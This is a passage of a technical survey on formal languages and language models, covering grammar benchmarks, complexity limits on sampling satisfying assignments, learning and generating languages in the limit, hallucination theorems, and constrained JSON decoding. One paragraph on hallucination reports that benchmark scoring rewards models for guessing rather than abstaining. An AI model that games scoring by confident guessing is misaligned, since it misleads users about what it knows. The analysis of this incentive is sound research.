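Grammars for real languages are much larger. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, had models translate between two invented languages using paired rules. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules. A different word order in the target language had almost no effect, but GPT-5 did best with Latin letters, worse with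 Cyrillic, worse again with Hebrew and very badly with Hebrew vowel marks.

The September 2026 models in the section on swaps handled inputs far longer than RELIC's 50 symbols, but following assignments is much easier than searching for a derivation.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A wrong answer can have several causes, and the overall score doesn't distinguish them. Each cause should lead to a different result if the test changes.

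| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Limit of a forward pass | the model succeeds with written steps but not without them, even after training to answer directly |
| Too few reasoning tokens | accuracy rises with a larger budget or when the model writes every intermediate state |
| Learned heuristic | answers follow a surface feature, and accuracy drops on invalid strings that are nearly valid |
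| Tokenisation | accuracy rises when each symbol is a separate word |
| Errors that build up over many steps | accuracy rises when the model starts from a correct later state |

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests Jev, a model that answers in a single forward pass. In texts of up to 20,000 tokens, Jev answered correctly in every test that only required finding or selecting a record. When the answer depended on all of a user's updates, Jev began making errors at two updates, and its accuracy was between 53% and 80% at sixteen. Nearly all its wrong answers gave an earlier state of the same user. A single pass was not enough for Jev on these questions, but the theorems cannot explain errors after only two updates, just as they cannot explain Qwen3.8-27B's errors on pairs of permutations.

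**Reasoning tokens.** What a model writes can matter more than how much. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of tracking objects through 20 actions:

| What the model writes | Median tokens | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| The state after every action | 852 | 86.6 |
| Only the key sentences | 38 | 69.4 |
| A narration of each change, without the resulting state | 648 | 43.8 |

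A long narration was worse than 38 well-chosen tokens. But *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) found that forcing five models to write out the state in detail made no difference, possibly because they already wrote down what they needed.

The reasoning must also stay available. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), the open model gpt-oss had to compute an MD5 hash, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. It could complete the run if its reasoning stayed in the context, but success collapsed without it. Moving exactly the same text from the reasoning channel to the visible message did not help, so the model had the information but did not use it properly. This failure depends on how the surrounding software formats the conversation, and someone reading a benchmark score could easily mistake it for a limit of the model.

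RELIC provides direct evidence that models use heuristics. GPT-4.1-mini accepted nearly all strings of 50 symbols, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings of any length. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) compares 90 published exercises in building finite automata with 180 new ones, and attributes the models' success mainly to memorisation rather than skill.

**Tokenisation.** A model may receive `aaabbb` as one or two tokens, and must then have learned how those tokens are spelled. ChomskyBench uses such strings, so putting spaces between the letters would help show whether tokenisation causes errors there. Tokenisation is an unlikely cause of errors in RELIC, where the symbols are separate words. GPT-5's trouble with Hebrew script could come from tokenisation, because tokenisers often split rare scripts into many pieces, but it could equally come from a lack of training text.

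**Accumulated errors.** *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) skipped the early steps of a task and started the model from the state those steps would have produced. Accuracy improved even though the starting state was more complex, so the number of steps itself had been lowering accuracy.

### Letting the model run a program

A model that can run code doesn't have to search for a derivation in words. This Python function solves any RELIC problem once the grammar is stored as two lists of rules:

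```
def accepts(words, lexical, binary):
    n = len(words)
    T = {(i, i+1): {A for A, w in lexical if w == words[i]}
         for i in range(n)}
    for length in range(2, n+1):
        for i in range(n-length+1):
            k = i + length
            T[i, k] = {A for A, B, C in binary
                       for j in range(i+1, k)
                       if B in T[i, j] and C in T[j, k]}
    return "S" in T[0, n]
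```

`T[i, k]` records which grammar symbols can produce the stretch of the input from i to k, as in the parsing method described in the section on brackets. Ten million checks take an ordinary computer a few seconds. For ChomskyBench, Dong and colleagues report that conventional programs took less than a millisecond per task, while the models' average times ranged from about ten seconds to six minutes.

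Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, measured how much running the code matters. They gave six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of algorithmic task:

| Method | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in words | 17.2 |
| The model writes a program and works through it in words | 17.4 |
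| Python runs the same program | 48.8 |

Having models write programs measurably improved their answers only when Python ran the programs. Tong and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to reliable execution. But 51% of the answers were still wrong even when Python ran the programs, so the programs often failed or solved the wrong problem.

The gap was larger on permutation puzzles, in which the solver must find moves that turn one arrangement into another. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that twelve models scored 76% to 94% with tools and 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone. A program can also do the search here, so this comparison measures more than accurate bookkeeping. Guo and colleagues attribute the failures without tools to an architectural limit on attention. Their evidence for this is weak, because they estimate that attention has far more capacity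 than the puzzles need, and the spreading of attention they measured accounts for only about a tenth of the growth in errors. The paper discloses that Wu is affiliated with two AI companies that may have commercial interests in tool-using systems.

When a model uses a tool, the accuracy of its answer depends on the parser and the grammar. If the grammar is in a file, the program can read it directly, which avoids copying errors. If the model has to write the grammar from a description, it often makes mistakes. In *NILE* (2026), a language model translated descriptions of formal languages into regular expressions or context-free grammars, and 80% of the translations were correct. Accuracy was very low for the context-free grammars, which need recursion even for simple counting. A notation closer to the wording of the descriptions raised overall accuracy to 92%.

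No algorithm can decide for every pair of context-free grammars whether they generate the same language, so developers usually have to test a grammar on examples. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) has a model write a grammar from a language's documentation, then tests the grammar by using it to classify examples withheld from the model. The examples must include invalid strings, preferably near misses like those Butoi and colleagues used, because a grammar that accepts every string would pass a test containing only valid ones.

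## Writing a satisfying assignment one symbol at a time

A parser receives a finished string, while a language model has to generate each symbol before the rest of the string exists. For some languages, generating a valid string this way is much harder than checking one.

One such language consists of logical formulas, each followed by an assignment of truth values that makes it true. Take the formula

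(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂).

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, only the assignments 01 and 11 satisfy this formula. Suppose they are equally likely. A language model given the formula should then write 1 for x₁ with probability 1/2 and 1 for x₂ with certainty. In the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂), x₁ has to be 1, although each half of the formula by itself allows x₁ = 0. The right probability for the first bit depends on which complete assignments satisfy the formula, and with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ candidates.

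### Language models as probability distributions

A recogniser accepts or rejects a string, whereas a language model gives each finite string a probability. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, does this by multiplying next-symbol probabilities:

p(w₁…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁) × p(end | w₁…wₙ).

A distribution over whole strings also determines the next-symbol probabilities. The probability of symbol a after the prefix u is

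p(a | u) = (total probability of strings that start with ua) / (total probability of strings that start with u).

These totals can have exponentially many terms, even if each term is easy to compute.

A probabilistic finite automaton is a machine that defines such a distribution. It picks its first state at random. In each state, it either stops or writes a symbol and moves to a next state, with fixed probabilities. It is deterministic if it has only one possible first state and the current state and the symbol written always determine the next state. In an n-gram model, for example, the next symbol depends only on the previous n − 1 symbols, so those symbols can serve as the state of a deterministic automaton.

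Nondeterminism makes probabilistic finite automata more expressive, although it doesn't do so for ordinary ones. Suppose a machine starts in state A or B with equal probability and stays there. At each step it stops with probability 0.5 in state A or 0.1 in state B, and otherwise writes an a. Long strings are more likely to come from B, so the overall probability of stopping falls from 0.3 at the start to 0.24 after one a and 0.19 after two, and keeps falling towards 0.1 without ever repeating a value. A deterministic automaton has only one stopping probability per state, so it would need infinitely many states to produce the same distribution.

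The table shows which distributions several kinds of network can represent.

| Language model | Chain of thought | Distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with masked hard attention, no positions | no | exactly those of deterministic automata that never count modulo a number |
| Simple recurrent network, fixed precision | no | exactly those of deterministic automata |
| Simple recurrent network, fixed precision | yes | exactly those of all probabilistic finite automata |
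| Transformer, fixed precision | yes | at least those of all probabilistic finite automata |
| Either network, unbounded precision | yes | exactly those of probabilistic Turing machines |

The first row comes from *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025). That row includes all n-gram models, which Svete and Cotterell had already built with hard or sparse attention (*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, 2024). Softmax attention is less convenient here because it can't give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero (*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, 2024).

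Recurrent networks may need to be large. Svete and Cotterell (2023) prove in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* that a network needs a number of neurons at least proportional to an automaton's number of states times its alphabet size to represent an arbitrary deterministic automaton.

The last three rows come from Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They treat a chain of thought as extra text that a simple program deletes afterwards. In the example with states A and B, the network first writes the state it has picked and then repeats it next to every symbol. It can then compute the stopping probability from the latest token alone, which a transformer can do without attention. The probability of a visible string is the total probability of all the chains that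 leave that string after deletion.

A probabilistic Turing machine chooses at random among its possible moves. A network can simulate it by writing down each move, as it would for an ordinary Turing machine. Nowak and colleagues do not claim that training finds such networks.

Results about recognisers do not always carry over to language models. Softmax transformers with a fixed number of bits and no position information cannot recognise the language of ab, abab, ababab and so on, but Yang, Svete and colleagues show that they can generate it, because the last symbol alone determines what may follow. These transformers cannot generate the language of aab, aabaab and so on, which requires distinguishing the first a of a block from the second. The difference between recognising and generating also explains why k layers were enough for k + 2 blocks in the experiments with alternating blocks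 of a's and b's. Those networks predicted next symbols, whereas recognising the strings would have required a layer for every block.

### When the next symbol is hard to compute

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, used formulas and their satisfying assignments to prove a limit on autoregressive models of any architecture. A valid string consists of a formula and an assignment that satisfies it. They give each valid string of length n the weight (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹ and every other string the weight 0. The weights add up to at most 1, because there are only 2ⁿ binary strings of length n. All assignments for one formula have the same length, so the satisfying ones are equally likely. A program can quickly compute the weight of any string by checking whether the assignment satisfies the formula.

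The theorem concerns models whose parameter count and computing time per symbol grow at most polynomially with string length. If NP is not contained in P/poly, no such model gives the right next-symbol probabilities for this distribution. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can solve, without a uniformity condition.

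The proof turns a next-symbol probability into a test of whether a formula F has any satisfying assignment at all:

1. Add a new variable in front of those of F.
2. Build a larger formula that is true in two cases: if all variables are 0, or if the new variable is 1 and the others satisfy F.
3. Give the larger formula to the model and ask for the probability that the first bit is 1.

The all-zero assignment always satisfies the larger formula, so the question always has an answer. For the formula at the start of this section, the valid assignments become 000, 101 and 111, and the first bit is 1 with probability 2/3. If F has no satisfying assignment, only the all-zero assignment is valid, and the probability that the first bit is 1 is 0. A model that computed these probabilities correctly would solve satisfiability, to which every problem in NP reduces.

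An approximate probability would also be enough to determine whether F has a satisfying assignment. If we add ten variables that can take any value, each satisfying assignment of F becomes 1,024 assignments. The probability that the first bit is 0 is 1 if F has no satisfying assignment and at most 1/1,025 if it has one, so an estimate within a factor of 30 of the true probability is accurate enough to distinguish the two cases. Lin and colleagues extend the result to randomised computation and to distributions in which every string has a positive probability.

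### What the assumption rules out

The theorem needs an assumption about circuits because training can take any amount of time and leave useful information in the parameters, just as a circuit can have information built in that was hard to find. The limit therefore holds however much data and computing power go into training. It does not apply to a model whose size grows exponentially, because such a model can store the answer for every formula up to a given length.

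Nobody has proved that NP is not contained in P/poly. The main evidence for this assumption is a theorem by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, which shows that if the assumption were false, an infinite series of classes above NP would collapse to its second level. Most specialists believe these classes are distinct. Proving the assumption would also prove P ≠ NP, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, doubts that any person or machine will prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime.

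The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not contradict the assumption, because the new algorithm's running time on formulas with n variables still grows faster than any polynomial in n. If we set the unknown constant in its exponent to 1 and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is still about 0.66n when n is 2¹⁰⁰. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm will never beat the satisfiability solvers people use in practice.

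Those solvers handle many large formulas without contradicting the theorem, which concerns the hardest ones. Lin and colleagues do not know whether most languages that are easy to check pose the same difficulty.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example that is hard for typical inputs as well. Each string states a number and then its two prime factors. A program that composes the whole string at once can pick two random primes, multiply them and write the product first. An autoregressive model has to factor the product to continue the string. If no efficient algorithm can factor products of large random primes, then for long enough numbers, the distribution of any efficient autoregressive model has almost no overlap with the correct one.

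### Ways around the limit

A model can do more computation before it writes the first bit, either by using a chain of thought to search through the assignments or by calling a solver. If the assumption holds, a chain of polynomial length is not enough for every formula, because the model with its chain would still be a polynomial-time computation with built-in parameters.

A model that composes both the formula and the assignment can first choose the assignment in hidden text, then write a formula that the assignment satisfies, and finally copy the assignment after it. If the formula is a series of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂", the model only has to make sure that each condition contains at least one true part. This method can produce every valid string of this form and no invalid one. It does not help when a user supplies the formula, because the hidden text then comes after the formula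 and the model has to search for an assignment that satisfies it.

**Generating and then checking.** A program can check each complete assignment the model generates and keep the first that satisfies the formula. Random guessing takes two attempts on average for the two-variable formula above, but about a million for a formula with 20 variables and only one satisfying assignment. A good model needs fewer attempts. If every attempt fails, the formula may still have a satisfying assignment.

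*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, training a model to write only strings that pass the check cannot always replace filtering. For some efficient model and efficient check, no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the first model's strings that pass the check.

Lin and colleagues compare the alternatives by the properties each one lacks. The last column shows which languages can be the set of strings to which a model assigns positive probability, if the assumption holds.

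| Kind of model | What it gives up | Possible languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive model | nothing | some languages in P, but not all |
| Model that only scores whole strings | efficient sampling | all languages in P, but no NP-complete ones |
| Autoregressive model with hidden text | efficient scoring of visible strings | all languages in NP |
| Lookup table | compact size | any language |

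The second kind of model can also improve an ordinary one. Lin and colleagues multiplied the probability that a pretrained network assigns to a string by a learned score for the whole string. This gave a small but statistically significant improvement in predicting text on all three datasets they tried.

### Invalid strings and strings that never end

Softmax gives every possible next symbol a positive probability, even when the right one is easy to compute, so every finite string also has a positive probability unless rounding turns a tiny number into zero. For the formula at the start of this section, this includes the invalid assignment 00, however well the model has learned the task. Excluding 00 requires something outside the softmax, such as a checker or a program that masks invalid tokens.

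Setting a minimum probability for whole strings would not separate valid strings from invalid ones. A valid string of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, far below that of many short invalid strings.

A language model may also never end its string. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model that writes a's and b's. At the start and after each a, it writes an a with probability 0.7, writes a b with probability 0.2 and ends with probability 0.1. After a b, it can only write another b. The finite strings have a total probability of 0.1 + 0.07 + 0.049 + … = 1/3, so the model ends up writing b's forever with probability 2/3.

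The same can happen even if the end symbol is possible at every step. In a recurrent network that Du and colleagues constructed, the probability of ending is 50% at the first step, then 27%, 12%, 5% and so on. It shrinks so fast that the network ends its string only about 70% of the time. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that the string hasn't ended after n steps is 1/(n + 1). This falls toward 0 as n grows, so the string ends with probability 1.

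Du and colleagues prove that a softmax transformer with a fixed number of layers ends its string with probability 1. Attention takes averages, so the network's vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text gets. The score of the end symbol therefore can't fall arbitrarily far below the others, and its probability stays above some constant c > 0.

The average length is then at most 1/c, which allows a billion tokens if c is one in a billion. In practice the software stops the model at a token limit, which can leave an assignment or a JSON document incomplete and invalid. The proof also assumes that the software samples from the full distribution. A sampler that discards unlikely tokens to keep out invalid ones may also discard the end symbol at every step, and then the text is no longer guaranteed to end.

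## Learning from examples to write only valid strings

Writing satisfying assignments can take too much computing time. Even with unlimited time, a learner has the problem that the examples it has seen may fit more than one language.

E. Mark Gold introduced the standard model of this problem in 1967. An opponent picks a language from a family known to the learner and shows its strings one at a time. The strings can come in any order and repeat, but each must eventually appear. After each string, the learner guesses a language from the family and gets no feedback. The learner identifies the language if, from some point on, it always gives the same correct answer, though it may have no way to tell when it has reached that point.

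A learner can identify every finite language by guessing exactly the set of strings it has seen so far. But Gold proved that adding a single infinite language to this family makes identification impossible, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) explain in their survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. No learner can therefore identify every regular language from valid strings alone. A learner can identify any context-sensitive language if it sees every string over the alphabet labeled valid or invalid, according to the abstract of Gold's paper in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography.

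### Why the examples may never settle the question

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses a simple family of languages that no learner can identify. For each integer i, the language Lᵢ contains all integers from −i upwards, so L₂ is −2, −1, 0, 1 and so on. The family also contains ℤ, the set of all integers. All of these languages are regular when the integers are written in binary.

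The opponent can defeat any learner as follows:

1. Show 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses L₀. This has to happen at some point, because the list, if continued forever, would be a complete presentation of L₀.
2. Show −1, then count up from 0 again, past the highest number so far, until the learner guesses L₁.
3. Show −2, count up again until the learner guesses L₂, and continue in the same way.

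Every integer appears eventually, so the opponent has presented ℤ. But the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often, so it never settled on ℤ, and more computing power would not help.

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the condition under which identification is possible. Each language L in the family needs a *telltale*, a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the family contains T and is a proper subset of L. In the family above, the number −i is a telltale for Lᵢ, because every language that contains −i also contains the rest of Lᵢ. ℤ has no telltale, because for any finite set T whose smallest number is −m, Lₘ contains T and is a proper subset of ℤ. If ℤ were removed from the family, a learner could identify every remaining language from the smallest number seen so far.

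With telltales, the learner can go through a numbered list of the languages and guess the first one that contains all the examples so far and whose telltale is among them. It can't keep guessing a language that is too large, because the true language would then be a proper subset that contains the telltale, which the definition of a telltale rules out. If the learner is a computer program, a single procedure must also be able to list the telltale of any given language, though it need not indicate when the list is complete.

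A small change to a family of languages can determine whether a learner can identify every language in it from examples. Angluin considered regular expressions built only from letters, concatenation and a repetition sign. If the sign means "one or more times", each string belongs to only finitely many of the languages these expressions describe, and a learner can identify them all. If it means "zero or more times" and the alphabet has at least two letters, no learner can identify them all.

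### Writing new strings without naming the language

A language model only has to write strings that belong to a language, not name the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, changed Gold's task to match. After each example the learner writes a string, and it succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings are valid and differ from the examples so far. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable family of infinite languages. A family is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as the context-free languages can.

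In Charikar and Pabbaraju's family of languages, the learner can easily succeed by writing a number larger than any it has seen. Such a number is valid from the first example onwards, whichever language the opponent has picked.

Other families have no such shortcut. The general method considers the first t languages on the list after t examples:

1. It discards every language that lacks one of the examples.
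2. It calls a remaining language *critical* if every earlier remaining language contains it.
3. It writes a new string from the last critical language.

Each critical language contains all the critical ones after it. The true language K also becomes critical after a finite time. If an earlier language lacks some string of K, the opponent must eventually show that string, which eliminates the language. Only finitely many languages come before K, so at some point no such language remains. From then on, the last critical language is K or a subset of K, so every string the learner writes is valid. The learner never finds out which critical language is K.

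To run, the algorithm only needs to test whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. It compares longer and longer finite parts of the languages.

The theorem sets no limit on how long the learner may write invalid strings. Charikar and Pabbaraju give another algorithm with a limit that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. If the true language is number z on the list, the algorithm writes only valid strings once it has seen z or m + 1 different examples, whichever is larger. Here m is the size of the largest finite intersection of the true language with any selection of earlier languages. If z = 5 and m = 20, 21 examples are enough. But the algorithm requires a way to determine whether such intersections are finite, and no program can decide this for every pair of context-free grammars.

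Generation is harder for uncountable families. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) shows that two families can each allow generation while their union does not. For families of any size, *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) finds that if some learner succeeds, then a learner that ignores the order and repetition of the examples also succeeds.

### Valid strings from a narrow part of the language

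A learner that always writes a number larger than every example so far writes no negative numbers once a non-negative example has appeared, so it misses half of the language if the language is ℤ. The general method has a similar weakness. Suppose the list is ℤ, L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, and the smallest example so far is −3. Then ℤ and L₃ are the critical languages, so the method writes only numbers above −3, even if the true language is ℤ. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output, and ask whether every valid generator has to give up breadth in this way.

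Charikar and Pabbaraju defined full coverage precisely. After some point, the examples can stop at any time and the learner must continue alone. It may then write only finitely many invalid strings. The examples it saw and all the strings it writes must together include every string in the language.

No learner can do this for the family of Lᵢ and ℤ. The opponent counts upwards as before, but now presents the next negative number (−1, then −2 and so on) whenever the learner, if given no more examples, would write only finitely many numbers outside the current Lᵢ. The learner would then miss infinitely many numbers below −i. The opponent repeats this for every i, so it presents all of ℤ, and the learner is too narrow for ℤ infinitely often.

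Full coverage is sometimes possible without identification. One example is the family that contains ℤ and every set of integers missing exactly one integer. ℤ has no telltale in this family either, so no learner can identify every member. But a learner that ignores the examples and writes 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on covers each language with at most one mistake.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies learning from examples drawn at random. It requires that, as the number of examples grows, the set of strings the model can write approaches exactly the set of unseen valid strings. The paper proves that a large class of generators, including models that predict one token at a time, cannot meet this requirement for families of languages that no learner can identify. Given invalid examples as well as valid ones, a generator can meet it for every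 countable family.

Partial coverage is much easier. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei put the strings of the language in a fixed order and measure the share of the first n that the learner writes, as n grows. They found an algorithm that eventually writes only valid strings and always reaches some fixed positive share. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), they report that the best share any algorithm can guarantee in general is 1/2. No algorithm can guarantee more because the opponent can show about half of the strings before the learner writes them, even if the learner knows the language.

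A share of 1/2 can still leave large gaps. In the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, ..., the positive numbers make up half of ℤ, so a learner that wrote every positive number and no negative ones would score 1/2. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also use a stricter measure, under which the learner must cover a given share of every sufficiently long stretch of the language.

For the family of Lᵢ and ℤ, a simple strategy reaches 1/2 on this measure too. The learner pairs 0 with 1, 2 with 3, −2 with −1 and so on. When an example appears, the learner writes its partner if that number is new, and otherwise a number larger than any so far. In this way it writes at least one number from every pair that lies in the language. It makes at most one mistake, because only one pair can lie partly outside the language. The trade-off in this family thus concerns full coverage, since a learner can cover half of every long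 stretch with at most one mistake.

Kleinberg and Wei prove that for every value from 0 to 1/2, some family contains a language for which that value is the largest share a valid learner can guarantee on the stricter measure. If the strings lie on a line, one learner can reach the best value for every language in the family. If the strings are points in a space of two or more dimensions, as when a model represents texts by vectors, the best learner for one language may have to do worse on another, in which case a designer has to decide which languages matter most.

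A learner can also gain breadth by making occasional mistakes forever. For example, it could write the next negative number as its 10th, 100th, 1,000th output and so on, and otherwise write numbers it knows to be valid. If the language is ℤ, it eventually writes every negative number. If not, the share of its output that is wrong still tends to zero. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that if the learner has to achieve breadth in time, it can make mistakes rare but cannot always eliminate them. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the error rate a learner needs depends on the family. For each error rate and each density, there is a family that allows that combination but nothing stricter.

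### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

A hallucination is a plausible but false output. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that answers every question. The program learns from pairs of questions and correct answers, and it hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one question wrong.

The proof is a diagonal argument. Number all the questions, and number all the stages of training of all the models under consideration. Then define the correct answer to question i as something other than the answer of model state i:

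| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model state 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model state 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model state 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Xu and colleagues define the correct answers so that every model state is wrong on at least one question. A program can compute these answers by running the models and changing their outputs. Xu and colleagues strengthen the result by making the correct answer to question i differ from the answers of all states up to i, so every state makes infinitely many errors.

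The theorem is correct, but it is weak evidence about any particular task. It applies to every program that always answers, including one that adds numbers without error, because the "correct" answers are chosen to contradict the program. If the task is fixed in advance, as with addition or parity, a program can be right on every input. Xu and colleagues conclude that models in the real world must hallucinate because the formal world is part of the real one. This follows for a model meant to learn every computable function, but not for a model with a restricted job. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the related objection that computers are useful even though some functions are uncomputable. Infinitely many errors can also be very rare in practice, for example if they all occur on questions longer than anyone asks.

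Xu and colleagues also point out that a model that always replies "I don't know" is never wrong. But a model that answers even one question outside its training data is wrong under some possible set of correct answers, because its examples are its only information about the truth. They accept that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets more information from a database or a calculator.

They also list specific tasks that are too hard for some or all models. One is deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do correctly in every case. Abstaining does help here, because a program that searches for a proof and answers "yes" only when it finds one is never wrong, though it leaves many questions unanswered.

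*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical argument about facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from other facts. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all true, and 200 of them occur only once. The standard Good-Turing estimate is that about 20% of further such statements will be new. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies, therefore gives new statements a total probability of about 20%. But it can't tell which new statements are true, and only one of the 365 possible birthdays for each person is right, so nearly 20% of the birthdays it states will be false.

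This argument does not cover facts that occur many times in the training text or that follow from rules, such as sums. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, which later training can change, for instance by teaching the model to output "I don't know".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the argument by comparing generating statements with classifying them as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used as a classifier by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If every such classifier gets at least 10% wrong on an equal mix of valid statements and plausible errors, a well-calibrated model must make errors in at least about 20% of its output, apart from some correction terms. The result doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors.

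The paper nevertheless regards hallucination as avoidable, because a model can abstain. It attributes the persistence of errors partly to benchmarks that give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. It proposes penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. Abstaining also withholds answers that would have been right, which is similar to the loss of breadth above.

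### When a program can decide what is valid

The theorems about learning assume that the learner doesn't know the rules of the language. For many formal outputs, such as JSON, the rules are public and a program can check whether a string follows them. Such a program could go through all strings in order of length and write only the valid ones. It would eventually write every valid string and no invalid ones, but far too slowly to be useful.

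A language model can propose better candidates for the checker to filter, as with satisfying assignments. Softmax gives every string a nonzero probability, so the filtered model can still write every valid one. If no candidate passes within the time limit, the system has to report a failure instead of writing an invalid string. The checker can also label the rejected candidates as invalid, which provides the invalid training examples that Gold's learner and Kalavasis and colleagues' learner need.

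The diagonal argument doesn't apply here, because the rules stay the same whatever the model writes. But no program can decide some formal languages, such as the set of programs that eventually halt. For these languages, a checker that always answers and never accepts an invalid string must reject some valid ones. It might accept only programs that come with a proof that they halt. A model limited to what the checker accepts will write only valid strings, but again not all of them.

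A valid output can also be false. The document `{"name": "Ada Lovelace", "born": "1815-12-11"}` is valid JSON, but Lovelace was born on December 10, and a JSON checker accepts either date. The statistical arguments therefore still apply to the facts in a formal output, even if a program can reliably check its form.

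## Writing JSON that must fit a schema

Instead of discarding invalid documents once the model has finished them, a program can prevent the errors as the model writes. At each step, it blocks every token that cannot lead to a valid document. This method, constrained decoding, is common for JSON that must fit a schema, which specifies the fields a document may contain and the type of value each one takes. The following schema describes a task that can have subtasks:

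```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "done": {"type": "boolean"},
   "sub":  {"type": "array", "items": {"$ref": "#"}}},
 "required": ["done", "sub"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The reference `"#"` points back to the whole schema, so every item in `sub` must itself be a task. Both fields are required, and the last line forbids any others. For example, `{"done":false,"sub":[{"done":true,"sub":[]}]}` is a valid document with one subtask.

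### From the schema to a mask

The program that does the blocking, a grammar engine, first translates the schema into a grammar. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a mechanical way to do this. A fixed set of fields becomes a chain of rules, an array becomes a rule that repeats itself, and a reference becomes a new grammar symbol. With the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, the example becomes:

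```
Task → {"done": Bool ,"sub":[ List ]}
Bool → true  or  false
List → nothing  or  Task Rest
Rest → nothing  or  , Task Rest
```

The engine then turns the grammar into an automaton with a stack. The state records the position within the current task. The automaton adds a marker to the stack when a subtask opens and removes it when the subtask closes. When the automaton reads a `}`, an outer list continues if the stack holds a marker, and the document ends if the stack is empty.

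| Text so far | Markers on the stack | Possible next characters |
|---|---|---|
| `{"done":` | 0 | `t` or `f` |
| `{"done":true,"sub":[` | 0 | `{` or `]` |
| `{"done":true,"sub":[{"done":false,"sub":[]` | 1 | `}` |
| `{"done":true,"sub":[{"done":false,"sub":[]}` | 0 | `,` or `]` |
| `{"done":true,"sub":[{"done":false,"sub":[]}]}` | 0 | none, the document ends |

Suppose that after `{"done":` the model assigns a probability of 50% to `true`, 20% to `false`, and 30% to other tokens, such as the opening quotation mark of `"yes"`. The engine sets the probability of the other tokens to zero and rescales the rest, so `true` gets 50/70 = 71% and `false` gets 29%. The sampler picks one of the two, the automaton moves to its next state, and the engine computes a new mask.

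*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that constrained decoding works with any method of picking tokens but requires access to the model's probabilities. Customers of a commercial service may not have that access, so some providers offer constrained decoding themselves.

Masks help small models most. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) tested two Gemma models on exam questions that had to be answered in a fixed format. A mask raised the share of answers that followed the format from 9% to 100% for the model with two billion parameters, and from 65% to 100% for the one with seven billion.

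### Tokens that cross grammar boundaries

The automaton above reads characters, but the model generates tokens, which often contain parts of several grammar symbols. For example, the token `]}` ends both a list and a task. An engine could allow only tokens that stay within one grammar symbol, but this can change the model's answer.

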